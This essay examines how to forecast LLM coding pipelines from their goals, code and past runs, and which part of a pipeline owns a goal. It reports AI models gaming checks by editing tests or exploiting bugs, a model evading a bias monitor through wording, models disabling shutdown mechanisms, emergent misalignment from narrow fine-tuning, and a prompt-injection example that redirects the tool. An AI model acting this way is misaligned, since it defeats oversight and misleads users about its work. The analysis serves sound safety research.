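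The code predicts the verdict, but the goal can still help to predict how the model will respond to it. If the error message shows that the test doesn't exist, a model trying to get the test to pass should look for it, find its new name and perhaps change the name back, if the permission rules allow this.

A loop pushes the project towards whatever the checker accepts, which may differ from what the user wants. The test in the running example checks only that the parser reads "31/12/2025" as 31 December. A model could pass it with code that treats the first number as the day only when that number is greater than 12. The parser would then read "03/04/2025" as 4 March, when the user meant 3 April. It would be correct to predict that the test will pass, but wrong to predict that the parser will read dates correctly.

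If the tests covered both dates, the two forecasts would agree. A forecast based on a goal stated in the user's terms is therefore only as reliable as the checker. When the checker is a second call to a model, a forecast that the user will get what he asked for should be much less confident. In the simulated shop, which used such a checker, about four in ten accepted results were wrong.

### Outcomes and next steps

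In the imagined ten-step run, the habit forecaster did slightly better than the goal forecaster as long as nothing had changed. That advantage disappears if we ask only whether the test will pass.

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on a grid with two equally short paths to the goal square, one of which contained a key that the agent didn't need. Either path serves the goal equally well, but the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. Knowing about this tendency would improve a prediction of the route by only about 0.09 bits per run. The key had little effect on whether the agent arrived. It reached the goal square in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it, a difference small enough to be chance with about a hundred runs of each kind.

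*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model carries out a coding task with several parts, researchers can read the next part from its internal state several tokens before it starts to write the code. This could help predict the next step, but only moments in advance and only with access to the model's internals.

For longer stretches, *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing their task, claims that we can forecast the second half of a run far better if we infer the agent's goal from the first half than if we forecast without a goal. It reports that this was usually true in its experiments. The claim is plausible, but it appears without figures, in a remark defending the use of words like "deceive" for AI agents. It also compares only forecasts with and without a goal, so it doesn't show whether the goal would predict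 better than the control code or a record of past runs.

### When a trial run is expensive or dangerous

An engineer who can run the date-parsing pipeline a hundred times should usually do so. But if the parser belongs to a billing system and the pipeline has a tool that emails invoices to customers, he can test a copy of the project with a mock email tool, but those tests won't show how the pipeline responds when a real customer replies. He can predict the response from the pipeline's goal without any trial, but not from its past behavior if it has never had an email tool. The code shows whether the permission rules would allow the email.

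Such a forecast has limits even if we have the goal right. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume an agent that always does what it believes is best for a known goal and has accurate beliefs about its old environment. They ask which actions an observer can rule out when the environment changes.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. It has treated many patients and knows exactly how well each treatment works for them. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. The observer knows that the AI wants patients to recover, but doesn't know what it believes about the second drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit everything in the record. Their equations give these chances of recovery:

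| | Old patients: treatment 0 | Old patients: treatment 1 | With second drug: treatment 0 | With second drug: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs A | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Beliefs B | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Given the same goal and the same record, an AI with beliefs A will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one with beliefs B will choose treatment 0.

In this example, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

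P₁(fixed level and recovery) + P₀(fixed level and no recovery) > 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities in the old record under treatments 1 and 0, and the "fixed level" is the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so he can't. Neither term can be larger than the share of old patients who already had that blood pressure. If the share is the same under both treatments, it has to be more than half before the observer can rule out anything. The guarantee is therefore available only when the new situation was already common in the old one.

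If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, he can't rule out any action, no matter how long the record is. The prediction also gets weaker if the AI has learned a slightly different goal, such as improving its own measure of health, which usually agrees with the real one. But evidence from several environments narrows the range of possible beliefs, and knowing what causes what can narrow it too.

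These worst-case results allow for any beliefs that fit the record, including very strange ones. A forecaster who is willing to treat some beliefs as unlikely can still make useful predictions. But the results do show that the forecaster needs to know what the agent believes about the new situation as well as its goal. A pipeline has an advantage here, because the control code shows what the model has received, and the developer can add a description of the new situation to the prompt.

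A forecast that is only probable may not be good enough for dangerous actions. For example, the goal can suggest that a pipeline might email an invoice to check whether the date is right. An engineer can then remove the email tool or require approval before each message. With that restriction in place, the engineer can predict from the code that no email will go out without approval, whatever the model's goal, unless the restriction has a flaw.

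### How to test the goal against the code

No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of predictions made from a pipeline's goal with those made from its code and prompts on the same runs. The closest is *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compares goals with programs written to imitate an agent. Its method, ROTE, shows a language model some of the agent's behaviour and asks for many short Python programs that could have produced it. ROTE then gives more weight to the programs that fit the behaviour best and runs them to predict the agent's next actions.

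AutoToM, one of the methods compared with ROTE, uses a language model to suggest what the agent wants and believes, then works out the best action. In a small grid with coloured blocks, the agents followed ten scripts, such as patrolling the walls or carrying green blocks to a corner. ROTE correctly predicted 52% of the agents' actions over several steps, and AutoToM 20%. When people carried out the same scripts, the figures were 33% and 16%. ROTE also did best at predicting which of 19 tools a language-model agent would use next in a simulated household.

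This result is weaker evidence against predicting from goals than it looks. The agents in the grid had six possible actions, and AutoToM's best scores were close to those of guessing evenly among them. With two of the three language models tested, AutoToM scored zero, which is worse than guessing, so it probably failed to produce usable predictions in those cases. A better goal-based forecaster might have scored much higher.

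The programs can also contain goals. For example, a program might find the nearest green block, plan the shortest path to it and carry the block to a corner. In the household, predictions got worse when the researchers required every program to be a strict state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. They suggested that methods based on goals and beliefs might suit such settings better. People predicted goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, better than ROTE did, but ROTE was better at some repetitive tasks.

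ROTE guesses a program from behaviour, so its results don't tell us how well an engineer could predict a pipeline from its actual code. An experiment that did so could work like this:

1. **Tasks.** Collect forty repair tasks like the date parser. Prepare seven versions of each: unchanged, file moved, search tool fails once, test renamed, one attempt instead of five, fault in a library that the pipeline can't change, and test much easier to edit than the code is to repair.
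2. **Code forecast.** Replace the model with a program that picks at random from the actions that the harness permits, and run the harness thousands of times. This shows what the code implies without any assumption about the model's goal.
3. **Habit forecast.** Run the real pipeline twenty times on the unchanged version of each task and count what it does.
4. **Goal forecast.** Give people the user's request, the project and the list of tools, but neither the control code nor the past runs. Tell them how well the model does on the separate parts of such tasks, so that they don't have to guess its abilities. A second group also reads the prompts.
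5. **Questions.** Ask for the probability of each possible next action at a few chosen points, and of four outcomes: a correct repair, a repair that passes the visible test but fails hidden ones, an edited test, and no accepted result.
6. **Scoring.** Fix all forecasts before the test runs, then compute the log scores. Allow no probability below 1%, so that one surprise can't cost more than 6.6 bits.

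Running each version ten times would take 2,800 runs. At 25 cents per run, the average in the comparison of seven harnesses, these would cost about $700, and the 800 runs behind the habit forecast would add about $200. The people's time would cost far more than the runs.

The most informative comparison is between forecasts that combine several sources. An engineer normally has the code and the past runs, and needs to know how much the goal adds to them. The researchers could use half of the tasks to find the best weights for averaging the code and habit forecasts, and then the best weights for averaging those two with the goal forecast. The difference between the two averages' log scores on the other half would show how many bits the goal adds.

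Different people should write the goals and design the changed versions, because someone who knows the changes could word the goal to fit them. The runs should also be short, since a pipeline's apparent goal may change over long ones. Knowing the goal will probably improve predictions most when the file has moved or the search tool has failed, and little when the code allows only one attempt. If it didn't help even in the first two cases, an engineer with the code and a good record would have little reason to use it.

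## Model, thread, character or loop: whose goal it is

Predicting a pipeline from its goal requires deciding which part of the pipeline has the goal. If the model has the goal of getting the tests to pass, the prediction should still hold after a developer moves the model to another harness. If the goal comes entirely from the retry code, the prediction should still hold after a developer changes the model, but fail if someone deletes that code. Philosophers have proposed several answers to what has the goals in a language-model system, mostly while asking whether chatbots have minds, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a tool that repairs software.

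### The model

The simplest answer is that the model has the goal. A developer who uses the same weights in a hundred pipelines puts the same trained tendencies into each. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations, and their evidence concerns the model, regardless of the conversation or harness it is in.

Researchers found further evidence by accident when they retrained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The retrained model expressed anti-human views and gave violent advice in answers to unrelated questions, while a copy retrained on secure code did not. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) connect this with "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Adding activation along the malicious direction produces the bad behaviour, and subtracting it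 suppresses the behaviour. So a narrow change to the weights can alter what a model tends to do in many unrelated conversations, as we'd expect if the model had the goals.

Chalmers rejects the model for three reasons. The model is an abstract function, which needn't be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, although the thing we talk to seems to change. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

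The first reason matters little for prediction, since we can work out a chess program's best move even though the program is abstract too. The third matters a lot, because the same model may repair a date parser in one conversation and write a villain's lines in another. A goal that covers both, such as doing what the context calls for, lets us predict very little until we know the context.

### The thread

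Chalmers prefers the thread. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, published by the Simons Foundation, he describes the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents" tied to "conversation-based memory threads". He reached this view partly by ruling out the hardware, since successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once. Each server receives the conversation's history from the one before, and a thread is a series of running copies of a model linked in this way. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a thread with an online shopping cart, which is still one cart even though many machines around the world store and update it.

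As with quasi-beliefs, a system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the desire, whether or not it has a mind. Chalmers can therefore say that a thread quasi-wants the test to pass without accepting Dennett's final step, that a system really has a goal if attributing the goal to it predicts its behaviour well.

Chalmers admits that a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks this makes the term too weak, because even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could quasi-want to know more about the person typing. He also notes that a single prompt telling the model to act as a villain reverses its quasi-beliefs at once. He would rather call quasi-beliefs predictions that depend heavily on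 context than psychological states.

Quasi-goals are easy to attribute, but this doesn't make forecasts worse as long as each one has to predict better than a rival hypothesis. The villain prompt is evidence against the model owning the goal, but much weaker evidence against the thread owning it, because the prompt is part of the thread. If a new instruction changes what the thread does next, a forecaster who has read it can change the forecast too.

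The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a single mind lasts through a conversation with a language model. Each reply is a separate processing event, perhaps in a different data centre, and he thinks the written record connects these events too weakly to make them one mind. He calls the appearance of a lasting conversation partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

Beckmann and Butlin answer him by describing the mechanism. As a model processes a text, it computes and stores vectors for each token, and it retrieves information from these stored vectors when it produces the next token. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such links when it predicts the 101st token of a text. Some of what these links carry looks like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before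 Claude began the line and steered the words towards that ending.

If another server running the same model takes over, it rebuilds almost the same stored vectors from the transcript. If a different model takes over halfway through the line, it gets the words "His hunger" but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and it may finish with "habit". Chalmers says the thread continues, while Beckmann and Butlin say one mind has probably replaced another.

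When a coding tool switches models partway through a task, whether a goal belongs to the thread or only to the first model's run depends on what that model wrote down. Suppose the first model has just written "repair the parser, leave the test alone" in its plan. The second model reads the plan and will probably follow it, so this goal can belong to the thread. If the first model had also settled on a particular edit without mentioning it, the second may choose another, so that intention belongs only to the first model's run up to the switch.

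In the date-parsing pipeline, the planning calls don't receive the full history of earlier attempts, so by Chalmers's definition the five attempts aren't one thread. If something is trying to pass the test across all five attempts, it has to be larger than a thread.

### The character

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues proposed in 2023 that we understand a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to models that talk about their own consciousness, and suggests thinking of the model as "playing the part of a character". On this view, the goals belong to the character, which would explain how one model can behave so differently in two conversations and fairly consistently within each.

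Beckmann and Butlin think recent evidence has weakened the objection that a model's characters are too fleeting to have goals. In one experiment, researchers had three open-weight models answer questions in 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and recorded the average activations for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions out of several thousand accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, although it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the dimension that accounted for the most variation ran from roles like the helpful assistant to more fantastical ones. This suggests that a model's characters form a fairly compact system in which the assistant has a recognisable place. The three models are small by current standards, and larger ones may have a different internal structure.

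Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use Dennett's idea of a real pattern to defend the view that the mind belongs to the character. They begin with a case that seems to count against them. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, she as a ruthless queen and he as a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next remark from her desire for order at court, but he can predict it equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the queen. The second explanation also covers the moments when Roberta breaks character. Assuming that the queen and the bard also have minds adds no predictions, so the queen has no mind of her own.

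Keeling and Street argue that a language model is not like Roberta. Several models may take turns producing one character, and early evidence suggests that outside ordinary dialogue a trained model produces text that makes no sense as the behaviour of somebody with beliefs and desires. If so, there is no player behind the character whose goals would give better predictions. Nor is the character merely imagined by the user, like Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people can each check their predictions about a chatbot character by asking it for something and seeing whether it refuses, but they would have nothing to check their guesses about Wilson against.

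This is a good reply to Birch, but its conclusion depends on the model itself having no coherent goals, and there is little evidence for that. It also fits conversations better than pipelines. Keeling and Street say that a character emerges as a user and a model form expectations of each other, but in the date-parsing pipeline most messages to the model come from a test program, which has no expectations. The model may still play the helpful assistant there, but in ordinary runs the assistant's goals and the model's goals lead to the same forecast. The forecasts differ when somebody changes the role and keeps the request. If a prompt told the model to repair the parser as a careless apprentice, a forecaster who knew only the model's usual habits would expect better work than one who took the role into account.

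### The whole loop

John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is the best-known argument about whether a whole can have what its parts lack. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. The "systems reply" is that the man is only one part, and that the system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and follow them in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

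Searle's answer is about understanding, so it has less force against a claim about prediction. If each call to the model stops after one edit and the control code keeps sending the work back, the whole system pursues a passing test even though no single part does so for long. Seong and colleagues, with their formula "Agent = Model + Harness", and Guo and colleagues, with their pair of model and harness, also identify the agent with the whole system, though for practical reasons.

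In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's beliefs can include information stored outside the brain. In their example, Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook. They count the address among Otto's beliefs even before he looks, because he always carries the notebook and trusts it without question, so it does the same job as Inga's memory.

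The plan file in the date-parsing pipeline is comparable to the notebook. The harness includes it in every planning call, and the model normally accepts it. If somebody secretly changed "repair the parser" to "remove the failing test", the model would probably try to remove the test on the next call. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, the file holds part of the pipeline's goal.

It is hard to decide how much to include in the thing that has the goal of fixing the parser. The pipeline also depends on the test file, the operating system and the power supply, but few people would include the power supply.

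### A group, or the person who asked

When several models work together, the goal might belong to the group. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group can have judgements and goals that don't simply repeat those of its members. Their argument relied on a puzzle about majority voting that also applies to a pipeline with three reviewing models. Suppose all three agree that the parser needs changing only if the test is current *and* the fault is in the parser.

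| Reviewer | Is the test current? | Is the fault in the parser? | Change the parser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. To act sensibly, the group needs a rule, such as voting on the first two questions and deriving the answer to the third from the results. With that rule, the pipeline changes the parser, although two of its three reviewers advise against it. We can predict this better from the group's judgements than from what most reviewers recommend.

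We might also say that only the user or the designer has a goal, and that the pipeline carries it out as an alarm clock carries out someone's wish to get up. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) calls such systems linguistic automata. People can command them by stating a goal in ordinary language, and the systems can partly check their results against it. The user's goal does explain why the run started.

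The user's goal, though, is a poor substitute for the pipeline's when making predictions. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an agent's goals come from its training data, two kinds of reward, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment, and that no person fully controls the combination. If a user wants every date read correctly but asks only for the failing test to pass, the pipeline may do only what he asked.

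### A replacement test

A forecaster can choose between these candidates by asking what happens when the other parts change. The goal belongs to the smallest entity whose goal still predicts after we replace the rest. In practice, the test has five steps:

1. State the goal and the behaviour that it should predict.
2. Compare its log score on the original pipeline with that of the best rival, such as a forecast from the control code. If the goal doesn't win, there's no predictive reason to look for an owner.
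3. Keep one candidate and replace everything else with parts that do the same job. Do this with several different replacements.
4. Score the same goal again, without rewording it to fit the new results.
5. Attach the goal to the smallest candidate for which it keeps its advantage.

We can rank candidates by size only when one contains another. A loop contains threads, but a model takes part in thousands of threads. A candidate can also be too small. Congdon suggests treating each generated token as the product of its own combination of weights and context, because a service could in principle switch models after every token. But if we keep the computation of one token and replace everything else, we can't predict what happens after a failed test, so a token is too small to have that goal.

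Replacements have to be able to do the job. If we replace a model with one that can't write code, the parser will stay broken, and we will learn only that the new model lacks the ability.

### Three versions of the date-parsing tool

**A capable model in a bare loop.** The control code runs whatever command the model requests, returns the result, and ends the run when the model says that it has finished. Nothing in the code sends the model back after a failure. Take the goal "get the date test to pass" and the question of whether the model makes another attempt after the test fails. The goal forecaster gives another attempt a probability of 0.9. The rival has read the code, which allows either answer, and gives it 0.5. If the model tries again in a share *q* of cases, the goal forecaster's average gain is

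*q* log₂(0.9/0.5) + (1 − *q*) log₂(0.1/0.5) bits per failed test,

which is positive when *q* is above about 73%. The table uses invented values of *q*.

| What we replace | Tries again after a failure | Goal's gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | +0.69 |
| The harness | 90% | +0.53 |
| The model, with another persistent one | 90% | +0.53 |
| The model, with one that gives up easily | 30% | −1.37 |

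If we replace the conversation with a request to translate the documentation, the model doesn't work on the date test. The goal of passing that test therefore belongs to the thread, provided that a persistent model continues it. The more general goal of finishing whatever the user has asked for belongs to the model, because it remains when we change the conversation or the harness but not when we switch to a model that gives up.

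**A weak model with retry code.** The model makes one edit and reports success whether or not the test passes. The control code runs the test and sends the model back if it fails, for up to five attempts in total. Someone who has read the code predicts another attempt with probability 1 after each of the first four failures and loses nothing. Someone forecasting from the goal still gives it 0.9 and loses 0.15 bits each time, so the goal fails at the second step.

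Something in this pipeline still behaves as if it wanted the test to pass. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the retry code raises the chance of success from 10% to 41%, and both figures stay the same if we swap in another model with the same chance per attempt. The loop is therefore the best candidate, much as a thermostat is for wanting a warm room. A user who sees only the tool's window may find it useful to describe the loop this way, but the engineer doesn't need to. Individual model calls may have smaller goals, such as making the change that the latest error message suggests, and these goals could predict the edits well.

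**A planner and a checker in conflict.** Suppose the planner is instructed to change as few lines as possible, and the checker, a second model, is instructed to reject any repair that doesn't handle every date format in the project. If we replace the checker with a test program, the planner should still propose small edits, so the goal of keeping edits small belongs to the planner's thread. If we replace the planner with one that has no instruction about the size of edits, the checker should still reject narrow repairs.

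The control code determines whether the planner's or the checker's goal has more effect on the outcome of the run. If the code returns every rejected plan to the planner, the plans will probably grow until the checker accepts one or the attempts run out. We can predict this from the checker's goal for any planner that responds to criticism, so the goal that best predicts the outcome belongs to the checker and the retry code together. If a developer changed the code to accept the planner's second draft whatever the checker decided, the planner's goal would predict the outcome better, even though neither model had changed.

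### From the bare model's answers to the agent's behaviour

A quicker way to find out a model's goals would be to ask it, and many safety tests do roughly this. They describe a situation, list a few possible actions and ask the model which it would take. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are weak evidence of what an agent built on the same model will do. They count a system as having a goal if attributing the goal helps to predict its behaviour, so their argument bears directly on predicting agents from their goals.

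They call the assumption behind the tests *scaffold-generalization*: what a model says about described situations carries over to what it does in real ones when it has a harness. They see four differences that could break it:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might tell the model that its developers will retire it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in an office would receive messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and an email about an update due the next day, and would have to notice for itself that it was about to be replaced.
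- **Outputs.** The questionnaire allows two or three answers. The agent can combine commands into long sequences, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** The questionnaire ends after one answer, while the agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts.
- **Internal processing.** The harness adds plans, memory and reasoning steps that the bare model doesn't have.

Some of the evidence shows only that a harness makes a model more capable. In the puzzle Game of 24, a simple harness raised a model's success rate from about 7% to as much as 74%, but that doesn't show what the model was trying to do. Studies of refusals are more relevant. Models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when working as agents, even without any trick to get round their training. In another experiment, developers' standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat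 but not in agentic tasks.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and say the question remains open. Newer models may do better if their developers train them inside harnesses, though a model trained in one harness may still behave badly in another.

Suppose the bare model, when asked, says it would not edit a test to make it pass, but in the date-parsing pipeline it edits the test after the third failure. The model may have described its own tendencies badly, or the tendency may exist only in the combination of model and harness. We can tell which by running the model in other harnesses. If it edits tests in most of them, the goal of passing by any means probably belongs to the model, and its answer was wrong. If it does so only where error messages repeat the instruction "fix the failing test", the behaviour belongs to the combination. Comparisons between harnesses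 suggest that a model's success rate often carries over from one to another, but they don't show that its willingness to edit tests does.

### Counting agents by their goals

Whose goal it is also matters to people who want to stop an agent from doing harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user whose Claude app offers to speed up his home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper models. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because one of these systems has connected through a defence contractor's network. Before anyone can assign blame, someone has to determine how many AI agents there were and which one made the connection.

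They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human being, as banks connect payments to customers, so that courts can hold that person responsible. "Thick" identity divides the AI systems themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty can change the right unit's behavior. They think the law will need both, because users and developers often can't foresee or monitor what an agent does.

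The division into agents should follow goals, as an example with twins shows. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever she or her twin Betty does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If instead each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty keeps doing wrong. Courts should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

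The same reasoning applies to shutting a system down. If all copies of a model share one goal, closing a single conversation barely affects that goal, and we shouldn't expect the model to resist. If each thread has its own goal, closing the conversation ends the only thing pursuing it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because of the risk that models act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this won't help if the goals belong to threads. An experimenter could test the two views by telling an agent that its conversation will end but its weights will survive, and then telling it the reverse. The agent would have to believe what it was told, and a model trained on stories about shutdown might react more to the mention of shutdown than to the difference between the two cases.

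Arbel and colleagues avoid having to find the boundaries between agents by proposing a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. A digital certificate would mark each of the company's actions. Because the company would hold the money and computing power its AI managers need, they'd have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and badly organised companies would fail. Over time, each company should come to act like a single agent. This depends on AI managers being good at recognising which systems share their goals, which nobody has shown, and the companies that fail might do a lot of damage first.

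### When there is no single owner

There may be no single answer to whose goal it is. Beckmann and Butlin report a proposal to count language models at different levels for different purposes, and Shanahan's suggestion that "I" in a model's output may refer to different things in different contexts. Beckmann and Butlin think it possible that no one solution is clearly correct.

The three versions of the date-parsing tool support a modest form of this reply. The goal of finishing whatever the user asks for belonged to the model, the goal of passing the date test belonged to the thread, and the goal of handling every date format belonged to a checker with its retry code. We can say exactly which part each goal belongs to, as long as we don't ask which part "the pipeline's goal" belongs to in general.

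Sometimes a goal belongs to two parts of a pipeline. Suppose a persistent model runs in a harness with retry code. If we remove the code, the model keeps trying, and if we swap in a less persistent model, the code makes it try again. By the test, the goal belongs to both, which is the right result. A developer who wants the pipeline to give up sooner therefore has to change both.

A goal is harder to assign when a model has been trained together with a particular harness, as some models now are. The goal may predict behavior well only when the two are together, and then the smallest system it can be assigned to is the pair. This doesn't prove that the pair is an agent in any deeper sense, because the model may only have learned habits that suit one set of tools.

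An owner may also change its goal during a run. *Position* (2025) notes that everything an agent perceives reaches the model as text, so ambiguous or hostile wording can change what the model takes its situation to be. If the date-parsing tool opens a web page that contains the sentence "the maintainers have asked you to delete the old tests", the thread may adopt that as its task. The forecast would then be wrong from that step on, even though the model, the harness and the user had not changed.

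## When the wrong goal is ascribed

A forecast based on a pipeline's goal can fail even when the pipeline behaves consistently. For example, the date-parsing tool may rewrite the failing test in run after run, although a forecaster assumed its goal was to produce a correct parser. The forecaster can easily think of another goal that fits, such as getting the test to pass by any means. That fit is weak evidence, because the forecaster chose the new goal after seeing the runs and still has to check whether it correctly predicts other runs.

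In three cases from 2025 and 2026, we can check what a forecaster would have predicted from the stated goal, from the code and prompts, and from a rival goal.

### Passing the test without solving the task

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In some runs the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these runs.

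| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. It didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. They differ so much because the first estimates the length of tasks the model will complete as asked, while the last estimates the length of tasks for which it will get a checker to accept its work.

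A forecaster who took the stated goal at face value would have expected the model to solve each task within the rules. That forecast would have been wrong every time on several long tasks, where METR had no data left after removing the cheating runs. An engineer who read the test code might have found some of the bugs, but couldn't have told how often the model would use them. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the engineer would have needed past runs with similar wording to estimate this.

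The rival goal, getting the run marked as a success, predicts the results better. It predicts mostly honest runs on easy tasks, where doing the work is usually the simplest way to succeed, and cheating where the work is very hard and a shortcut is available. The prediction of cheating fits the missing data on the long tasks. But a forecaster who relies on this goal still has to know where the shortcuts are, and nobody seems to have published such a forecast before the evaluation. METR's rule for counting cheating shows that METR expected some cheating, which is a much vaguer prediction.

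A model can also get past a checker out of habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided on them. Its trainers rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch.

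We could say that the model wanted to hide its bias from the monitor, or that it had acquired a reflex of writing critically about certain people. Both explanations predict the same summaries in training. The three Google DeepMind researchers who discuss the case thought the reflex more likely, because the training was so narrow, but they wanted further investigation. We could test this by telling the model that nobody monitors the summaries any more. If it was hiding its bias, it should start to mention nationality, the easiest way to inform the second copy, whereas a reflex should leave the summaries unchanged.

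### Models that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran more than 100,000 trials for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. It gave thirteen language models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the mechanism to complete the task. Palisade attributed this to the unfinished task, though the results are easy to read as a sign that models want to survive.

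Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a similar setup in a 2025 investigation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to work through a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command, and submit all its answers at the end. When it requested the third problem, it was told that the next request would shut down the machine. Complying with the shutdown would prevent it from submitting its answers.

The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. This standard is stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance. The team ran each version 1,000 times.

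| Version | If it wants to survive | If it wants to finish the problems | If it follows the user's priorities | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | Resists | Resists | Unclear | 7% |
| User says in advance to allow a shutdown | Resists | Resists | Probably complies | 84% |
| User adds that allowing it comes before everything else | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| User also says that a newer model will replace it | Resists most | Resists | Complies | 100% |
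| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | Resists | Complies | Complies | 100% |

In the first version, 93% of runs didn't comply, but not all of them were sabotage. The model often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which helps it finish the maths but doesn't help it survive.

If the model had wanted to survive, it should have resisted most when threatened with replacement. A forecaster who gave resistance even a 10% chance in that version would have lost about 150 bits over the 1,000 runs. Wanting to finish the problems explains why the model accepted a shutdown once its answers were in, but not why it gave up on the problems when the user ranked the shutdown first. The goal of following the user's priorities predicts both results, but it makes no definite prediction for the first version, where the user hadn't said which instruction mattered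 more.

The code left both outcomes open, since it shut the machine down at the next request but didn't prevent the model from trying to tamper with the script. A close reader of the original prompt could have noticed that it led to two incompatible demands, and might have predicted inconsistent behaviour, but not the figure of 7%.

The team based their explanation partly on the model's reasoning. When the user had asked it to allow a shutdown and it didn't comply, its reasoning always mentioned the unfinished task or the answers it would lose. The team then adjusted the prompt after seeing how Gemini misunderstood it, so the 100% for Gemini partly results from fitting the prompt to the model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were a better test because the team hadn't designed the wording for them. Neither model resisted in 500 runs of each clarified version, although a true rate of up to about 0.6%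 is compatible with that.

Palisade had less success with clearer instructions. Some OpenAI models interfered with the shutdown even when Palisade told them that allowing it had priority over any other instruction. The Google DeepMind team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own in their setup, so small differences in phrasing can matter. Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message. Developers usually intend the system prompt to have more authority, so anyone predicting from the user's and developer's priorities would have expected the opposite.

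People disagree about whether this should reassure anyone. A system that has been switched off can't finish its task, so almost any goal gives it some reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not it cares about its own survival. The Google DeepMind team regard the behaviour as an accident caused by unclear instructions, which a developer can correct. Their critics answer that developers can only correct behaviour they have anticipated, and that an instruction about shutdown won't stop a model from doing something else that its task seems to require. The two sides' predictions agree for the cases in the table and differ for situations that the instructions don't mention.

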